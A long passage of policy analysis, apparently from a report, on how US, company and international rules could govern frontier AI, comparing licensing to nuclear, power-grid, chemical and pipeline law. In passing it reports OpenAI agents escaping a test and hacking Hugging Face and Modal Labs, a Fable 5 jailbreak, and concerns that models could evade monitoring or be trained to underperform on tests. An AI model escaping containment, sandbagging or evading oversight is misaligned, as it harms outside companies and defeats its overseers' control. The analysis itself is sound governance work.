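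Bullock thinks a federal agency could also oversee developers better than the states can. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still pay, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the auditor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act.

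But Bullock opposed the Great American draft as written because of how it would override state law. Replacing state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects would be a fair trade. But courts would probably read "specifically regulating" model development more broadly, and states would lose laws for which Congress offered no substitute. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI raised a similar objection, telling Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

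Obernolte and Trahan moved towards the trade Bullock described. The FRONTIER Act's override covers state rules on disclosure, audits and reporting, and leaves states free to protect children, apply general consumer and criminal law, and regulate businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for federal penalties. A state could probably still require a shutdown switch, since that falls outside the three subjects.

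The FRONTIER Act's text sets no end date for its override of state law, although news reports have continued to describe a three-year override, which was the term in the Great American draft. If Commerce issued weak rules, states could not replace them with stronger ones. The bill also bars state laws that impose "new" obligations, but it does not make clear whether that includes the laws California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

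Anthropic's position is closer to the states'. It wants Congress to override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and then only for functions Congress has expressly taken over. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak.

### After the November elections

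None of the proposals has become law, and all will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Thune was unsure whether his own draft would gain support.

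The Democratic majorities that take over in January make a hearing and a vote more likely. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. Cantwell would normally be next in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which could make a broad override of state law harder to pass. But Obernolte sought a Democratic partner for months because he wanted an override, and Republican votes may depend on including one.

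Those votes matter because Trump could veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour light-touch legislation.

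Disclosure and audit rules fit that description best, since the companies already promised outside audits in the September accord. The emergency power is harder to predict. It would give Trump's Commerce Secretary clear authority to stop a dangerous model, but the exclusivity clause would take away much of the freedom the administration used in June, and Trump may not think he needs to make that trade.

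## The view that authority should rest with an international organisation

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a training run in California but not one in Hangzhou. People who want an international organisation to hold this power base their case on that limit. They argue that strict national rules drive AI work and its customers abroad, that no government will slow its own companies while rivals carry on, and that the worst accidents would cross borders.

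The June export order gave some evidence on the first point. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats three events as responses to the order. The day after Anthropic switched off its two models, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business can download, and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the order probably affected its marketing more than the model itself. The episode is better evidence that customers will look for other suppliers than that laboratories will move.

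The fear of slowing down alone reflects a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off cooperating but each gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. An organisation that could check on both governments might change this, because neither would have to rely on the other's word. Graylin and Rosenwasser think Washington exaggerates the danger, since China already requires a security assessment before any public AI service launches, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. But this requirement covers only public services, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything.

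The simplest argument for an international organisation is that harm from AI can cross borders. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The timeline is one executive's guess, but a botnet can use computers in Nigeria as easily as in the United States, and Nigeria has no say over how an American company tests its agents.

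### How much the United States can control alone

Washington has far more control over chips than over models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip. He also said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A year earlier, Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor the United States can control in whether China catches up (Chhabra, 2025).

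Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, expected the models to match Fable 5 within months of the June order. In December, the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that chip controls failed because the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. That does not follow, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

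Copying may be another reason for the narrowing. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reported that in April the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is right, some Chinese progress depends on American progress, and a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat. That would weaken the argument that national restraint is pointless.

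Smugglers evade the chip controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, so the scale of smuggling is very uncertain. Chinese companies have also rented chips in overseas data centres, a practice the Commerce Department moved to restrict on November 16.

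Open-weight models are harder still to control, because an American company can run a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, leaving no foreign service for Washington to block. Many developers now choose Chinese open-weight models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, these models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because the service attracts price-conscious developers and does not count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

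The United States can therefore stop its own developers and slow foreign ones. That may be enough to keep a lead, but it does not guarantee that nobody builds a dangerous model or make it possible to withdraw one after a foreign laboratory has published it.

### What an international organisation might control

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, the agency would carry out inspections, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. It would also restrict the deployment of such systems, a power well beyond any the nuclear inspectors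 have.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes a similar proposal in reply to Amodei's essay. It would give a body with wider legitimacy than any one alliance the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The United Nations would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting standards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter and seeks a halt.

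*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and others, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whether each country regulates its AI developers properly, leaving governments to deal with the companies. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country and would stop selling that country specialised inputs such as chips. International aviation works partly this way. Auditors assess a state's safety oversight, and other states can restrict its airlines.

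The plan appeals to the United States because Commerce or a new federal office would keep direct power over American companies. It also gives holdouts a reason to join. But it covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a project into its defense ministry to avoid oversight. Trade limits can also hurt the countries that impose them. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, so cutting China off could be costly.

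The term "joint laboratory" covers two very different proposals. Supporters of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, want countries to pool money, chips and researchers. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, used the comparison in February 2025 for a plan to fund large European computing centres. A laboratory of this kind would control only its own research, so OpenAI or DeepSeek could carry on as before.

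Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international laboratory develop the most advanced AI, with a moratorium on such development everywhere else. This would end the race to develop such AI and shut down every existing developer's frontier business. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, would instead spread power across more companies and countries. It would also delay superintelligence until 2040 and force more transparency.

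**A multinational company.** *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) draws on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States led its creation in 1964, and an American company, Comsat, began with about 61 percent of the ownership and votes. The American share fell as more countries joined and invested.

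Of these models, Intelsat seems the most likely to be accepted by an American President, because the United States would start with a majority and partners would share the cost. But when Intelsat was founded in 1964, nobody was running a global commercial satellite network. An AI version would have to buy out, absorb or compete with companies that already have hundreds of millions of customers. China would also have little reason to join an enterprise in which the United States could outvote it, so this design might unite America's allies but leave the main rivalry, between the United States and China, unchanged.

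### The case against a world body

Critics expect rivals to refuse to join, or to join and cheat. The distillation dispute shows how little the American side trusts its rivals. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times is just as suspicious of Washington, accusing it of pushing global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. Amodei supports coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but warns that verifying compliance will be hard.

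Cheating is especially dangerous when the leading country is only months ahead. If inspectors took six months to discover a secret training run, the country that obeyed the rules could lose its whole lead before anyone noticed. Anthropic therefore argues, in its scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and protect their advantage in computing power. In June, it also became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The two positions are compatible if a large lead gives the United States time to notice cheating and respond, but they conflict if China sees the effort to keep that lead as proof that the talks are not serious.

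A second objection is that a world body might have too much power. Altman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. An organisation that could find every large training run would know a great deal about the world's computing, and governments might use that knowledge for other purposes. A single permitted laboratory would be worse if a faction captured it, since nobody outside could build a competing system. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly argues that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI profits from that competition, but its argument is still a reason not to permit only a single laboratory. The argument is much weaker against an inspectorate, which would leave several developers in business.

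The same body might also freeze progress at the wrong time. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of powerful ones. If governments had set a ceiling then, they might have prevented the danger but also denied researchers the models they needed to study it. Supporters can reply that the ceiling should rise as safety methods improve. Someone would then have to decide when to raise it, and governments that were behind would gain by delaying.

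The practical alternative is to begin with fewer countries and weaker commitments. In Amodei's plan, each company first gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments seek global coordination, though he does not insist on this order. Anthropic has already committed to giving evaluators this access, sooner than treaty negotiations could have arranged it.

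In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools to pace AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Washington think tank IFP proposes modest tasks for governments in response. American and Chinese officials would use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying compliance, while countries with national AI institutes would work together on the technical side. This work could start now and would be useful to an inspectorate later. But guidelines would not stop a government that decided to race, so the Toda Peace Institute wants an organisation with authority to impose restrictions.

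### Limits agreed among companies

The developers could also set limits themselves. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The laboratories would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and points to its own September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

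OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score developers get from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A lower score means the model predicts text better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores even though they help competitors, and Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the disclosure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz also quotes a commenter from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than counting computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation.

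Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well, and loss does not measure the resulting improvement.

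*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which come from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A company could also change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. He would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures address his objections to loss but give an auditor more work, because companies would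 have to agree on the tests and make sure models aren't trained to underperform on them.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hold back better products could look like such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company adopts the common limits individually. That is safer than a signed agreement, but a court can infer an agreement from conduct and public statements, and Amodei and Altman have both called publicly for limits.

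The President could reduce the risk by approving a pacing agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but he would have to treat pacing as a matter of national defense. Even then, any company could leave the agreement, and it would not cover Chinese developers unless they chose to adopt the same limits.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have created several international forums on AI, but none can order a developer to stop. The UN General Assembly set up two in August 2025, neither of which has the power to inspect a laboratory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research on AI's risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

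The Trump administration opposes even this much. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. A year after Kratsios spoke, Altman, the head of a leading American developer, told the Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, which was more international coordination than his government wanted.

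The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has gone further with a treaty. Its framework convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Countries have more freedom in how they address private companies, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it. Ratification would do little to control frontier training, because the convention creates no licensing body and its security exception covers much of what concerns the US government.

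Talks between the United States and China are more promising, mainly because both governments want them. They began badly. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, led by Chhabra, then at the White House, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement.

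In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent expected the dialogue to also cover methods of testing advanced models before release. An alert channel could help contain an accident like the one at OpenAI, but only if a government knows about the accident and chooses to report it.

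After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that agreement. It records Xi's call for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. A later inspectorate would need both governments to accept the same text, and they have not published one for this agreement.

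The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained in dispute afterwards. According to Brookings, the unsettled issues include open-source models, China's access to American models, and the link between chip controls and the dialogue. These are also the issues an international body would most need to regulate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

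## Whether nuclear, power-grid and chemical-security laws carry over to AI

Even under an international agreement, a federal regulator would probably have to write rules for American developers and check that they obey them. Congress has created such regulators for other dangerous industries. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use reactor licensing, aircraft certification and drug approval as models for approving AI systems. Lawmakers could also borrow from the security rules for power grids, chemical plants and pipelines.

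| Law | What brings a company under it | Who writes the standard | Who inspects | What officials can order in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Building or running a reactor, or holding nuclear material | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission's own staff | Immediate shutdown |
| Federal Power Act, section 215 | Owning, operating or using the high-voltage grid | An industry body, with federal approval | The industry body and its regional branches | Nothing under this section |
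| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Owning, operating or using the most critical parts of the grid | No standing standard | Nobody | Whatever the Energy Secretary thinks necessary to protect the grid, for 15 days at a time |
| Chemical-facility programme (2007–2023) | Holding a set quantity of a listed chemical | Homeland Security set goals and each plant wrote its own plan | Homeland Security | Extra security or a halt to operations |
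| Pipeline directives (since 2021) | Notice from the government that a pipeline is critical | Transportation Security Administration | The same agency | New directives without public comment |
| Incident-reporting law of 2022 | Belonging to a critical-infrastructure sector and meeting further criteria | CISA | Nobody, though CISA can issue subpoenas | Only information |

### Reactor licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The 1954 act let private companies own reactors if they first got a licence, so every nuclear company has needed permission from its first day. Frontier AI developers already have products on sale, and a licensing law would need rules for those products until officials can review them.

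The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Bills that put AI oversight in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, risk the same conflict.

A reactor's owner needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before building the plant and before running it. NRC inspectors then work on the site full time. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

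Under a similar system, Anthropic would need one permit before training a model and another before selling access to it, and federal inspectors would be on site throughout. Mark and Scher analyse a version with checkpoints at training, remote access and the release of weights. It would cover purely domestic cases, which export law does not.

The main difficulty is speed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That wait is tolerable for reactors built to run for decades but far too long for an AI model.

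Changing the rules takes a long time too. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment takes 30 to 60 days, and a second review can take up to 90 days. An agency needs a separate clearance to ask ten or more companies the same questions. The steps they list for that clearance take 208 days, followed by a final review of up to 60 days.

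One proposal is for Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the usual rulemaking procedures. The law already exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, and agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause. After the September 11 attacks, the aviation authorities used the good-cause exception for a rule on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk. A federal appeals court upheld this use of the exception, even though the authorities had not issued the rule until 2003. The delay caused by rulemaking procedures can therefore be avoided, but outsiders would lose their main chance to point out mistakes.

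Knowing what to approve is a harder problem. Nuclear engineers can calculate how hot a reactor core will get if the pumps fail, but nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it will help someone break into a hospital's computers, so testers have to run the model to find out. The government also had the nuclear experts in 1946, because it had just built the bomb, while most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

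### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Acts control knowledge as well as reactors. Data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone works it out, even if that person is a professor with no government funding. It is often called "born secret" because no official has to classify it first.

The Institute for Law & AI has outlined how the Energy Department might use this power on AI without new legislation. A sufficiently advanced model might infer weapons data from public sources. The department could declare by regulation that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to do so, require permits for them, and ask a court to stop any developer that goes ahead without one.

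The institute thought this somewhat unlikely. Officials might struggle to show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used against the United States, and a court might treat the permit as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The power would also not cover much of what worries officials. If Anthropic showed that Fable 5 could not produce nuclear-weapons data, the department would have no grounds to withhold a permit over the model's hacking ability.

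The government tested born secrecy in court in 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*. It sued to stop a Wisconsin magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer, Howard Morland, had compiled from public sources. A federal judge blocked publication, but the injunction was useful only until someone else published similar information. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had done so, and the magazine then ran the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the secrecy provisions were valid.

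Mark and Scher regard the Atomic Energy Acts as a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they expect enforcement to be much harder than it is for nuclear research. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build it, whereas anyone who learns a better training method can use it with enough computing power. Someone who steals a model's finished weights doesn't need to train it at all.

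Secrecy would work best for methods that Anthropic already hides from its competitors, since few people know them. It would work worst for ideas that university researchers could discover independently, where the free-speech objection is also strongest.

### Power-grid standards and emergency orders

One answer to the shortage of government experts is to use the industry's, as the grid law does. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and Congress made them compulsory in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

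The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, drafts the standards, and a draft normally needs two-thirds support in a ballot of utilities and other interested groups. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back, or tell NERC to address a particular danger, but it cannot write the standard itself. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

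NERC has moved quickly when the commission set a deadline. In April 2013 gunmen shot up a substation near San Jose, California. The commission waited until March 2014 to act, but then gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard and approved one that November. A standard for supplier security took much longer. The commission asked for it in July 2016, and utilities did not have to comply until October 2020. NERC enforces its rules, and in 2019 it fined a utility $10 million for 127 security violations.

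An AI version of the power-grid system would have Anthropic and its competitors draft safety standards for a federal agency to approve. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could grow into the drafting body. But utilities have reasons to cooperate that AI developers lack. A failure at one utility can black out its neighbours, most utilities don't compete for the same customers, and regulators usually let them charge customers for the cost of compliance. AI developers are racing each other, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. With so few frontier developers, two or three could also block a strict standard, and the agency could only keep returning weak drafts.

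Congress added the emergency power, section 215A, in December 2015. The President must declare in writing that a grid security emergency exists, which can be an actual or imminent cyberattack, physical attack or solar storm. The Energy Secretary can then issue orders, without notice or a hearing, to the companies that own, operate or use critical parts of the grid. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if the President makes a new finding. No President used the power in its first nine years, so nobody knows how well it works.

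Section 215A might already apply to an AI developer in one unusual case. If a model running in a data centre were attacking the grid, the Secretary could arguably order the local utility to cut off the building's electricity. That would not stop copies of the model running elsewhere, and the Secretary could not use this authority to protect hospitals or banks.

Renewals can make a short order last a long time, as has happened under an older power over the grid. In May 2025 the Energy Department used section 202(c) of the same act to keep a Michigan coal plant open for 90 days past its planned closure, and then renewed the order more than once. The FRONTIER Act's renewable 90-day orders carry a similar risk, although a court could review each renewal.

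### Chemical plants and pipelines

The chemical-facility programme began in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing up a plant. The Department of Homeland Security listed more than 300 chemicals, set a threshold quantity for each, and required plants that held more to report it. The department sorted the high-risk plants into four tiers, and each of those plants wrote a security plan to meet the department's goals. Officials could reject a plan that fell short of those goals, but not merely because it lacked a particular measure, such as a certain type of fence.

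If chemical-security rules were adapted to AI, they would apply to Anthropic based on computing power instead of tonnes of chlorine. The company would report any training run above a threshold and write a plan to protect the model's weights, and inspectors would check that the plan worked. Because officials would set goals and leave the methods to the company, Anthropic could update its defences as attackers improved. This approach is well suited to preventing theft, one of the dangers that officials cite, but it would not address what Anthropic's own customers did with the model.

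The threshold carries over less well. A tonne of chlorine is no more dangerous now than it was in 2007, but a computing threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Each time officials lowered it, they would bring more companies under regulation.

The programme's record is mixed. It relied on companies to report themselves, and a fertiliser business in West, Texas, had not told the department about its ammonium nitrate before an explosion there killed 15 people in April 2013. That month, the Government Accountability Office estimated that the department might need another seven to nine years to review the security plans it had already received. The department later cleared most of the backlog, and by 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk plants.

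The legal authority for the chemical-security program expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill without debate. After the lapse, inspectors could no longer require anything of chemical plants or check workers against the terrorist watch list. An AI law with an expiry date could also lapse, even if almost everyone supported it.

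Pipeline security shows how fast an agency can act if it already has the legal power. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and the company shut the pipeline down for several days. Until then the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had relied on voluntary guidelines, and in 2014 its pipeline security branch had the equivalent of one full-time employee. The TSA also had no industry body to rely on, because oil and gas have no equivalent of NERC, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* notes.

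Within three weeks of the attack, the TSA ordered the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report cyber incidents and name a security coordinator. In July it issued a second directive specifying which defences they had to install. Operators complained that this directive was too rigid for their equipment, and a year later the TSA replaced it with goals that each company could meet in its own way. The TSA kept renewing the directives and did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

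An AI agency with this power could have required Anthropic in June to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak by a set date while the model stayed online, a much milder response than the export order. But no agency has a mandate over AI comparable to the TSA's. The TSA could act quickly only because in 2001 Congress made it responsible for security in all forms of transport and let it issue urgent directives without public comment.

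### The incident-reporting law

After the Colonial attack, Congress also passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Covered companies will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena a company that fails to report.

None of this binds companies until CISA's rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline, and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on November 10 and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents then. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that nobody outside the government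 has seen the final text and that the range of companies covered is still in dispute.

The 2024 proposal covered every company that was in a critical-infrastructure sector and too large to count as a small business. Anthropic is easily large enough, so its duty would depend on whether it belongs to such a sector.

Even if the law covers Anthropic, it was written for companies that suffer attacks. Anthropic would have to report the theft of its model weights, but if a criminal used Claude to break into a hospital, any duty to report would fall on the hospital. If one of Anthropic's models escaped from a test and got into another company's network, any duty to report would probably fall on that company, although Anthropic would know much more about the cause. Congress also barred agencies, in most cases, from using these reports to regulate the company that sent them. This makes companies more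 likely to be candid, but a regulator could not build a case against a developer from the developer's own reports.

### What a critical-infrastructure designation does

A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts it into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. Under the provision reproduced on Congress.wiki, the Secretary of Homeland Security can recommend changes to the list of sectors and the President decides whether to make them, so Congress would not need to vote to add AI.

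Neither AI nor data centres are among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but both may belong to the information technology sector, which covers hardware, software and related services. That description fits a cloud company's data centres and arguably Anthropic, but officials have not publicly settled the question. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) that AI lacks formal recognition as critical infrastructure, and asks the President to create a new sector that would include developers, data centres and chipmakers. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a narrower 17th sector only for AI data centres.

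Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI, a programme the department launched in July, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA may therefore be able to add Anthropic or OpenAI without waiting for the President to create a sector.

Designation as critical infrastructure mostly brings companies help. According to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), a company can get free incident response, security software and threat intelligence. It also gains an official channel for sharing information with competitors and the government, although the administration abolished the old legal framework for confidential talks in 2025 and is still setting up its replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the sector partnerships as voluntary.

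A designation has legal force mainly where another law refers to it, as the incident-reporting law does. It does not itself create a licence, a safety standard or a power to stop a product. ARI implicitly accepts this, because it separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements. The strict rules for reactors and the grid come from their own statutes.

Officials have also not always chosen well what to protect. The Congressional Research Service reports that a federal database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. CISA now judges proposed sectors by whether a disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave a gap, and whether coordination would help. AI could probably meet these criteria, but they concern the harm from losing a service, whereas the usual case for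 regulating frontier developers concerns the harm a working model might do. Officials who had declared Anthropic's models vital to the country might also find it hard to justify shutting them down.

Critics fear that the designation would be used against the public. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who say it would mainly help companies and federal agencies exchange information about people who oppose AI. This has not happened. Still, exchanging threat information is one of the main purposes of a designation, so a law could reasonably limit what companies may share about protesters.

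CISA might also struggle with the work because in September it was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

### Chips and data centres as the point of control

Supporters of licensing respond to the objection that software has no equivalent of uranium by pointing to chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, made by a few manufacturers and housed in large data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. On this view, the government should license the data centre, as it licenses a reactor, and require the operator to report large training runs.

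This would let officials act before any weights exist to copy. It would also give them a second source of information, because Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, which could report a large training run even if Anthropic did not.

The comparison between AI chips and fissile material has limits. Highly enriched uranium has few uses outside weapons and reactors, while the same chips can train a dangerous model, run a harmless one or forecast the weather. An inspector can identify uranium with instruments, but counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, so officials would need monitoring equipment or the operator's records. Mark and Scher also acknowledge research suggesting that developers may eventually be able to train advanced models on less specialised hardware, without huge data centres.

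Controlling data centres also becomes less effective once a model is trained, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Officials could still act through Anthropic if the company kept its weights secure, but if someone stole or published them, the government would have to watch a much larger number of ordinary computers, many of them abroad.

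## How courts have treated national security action against a developer

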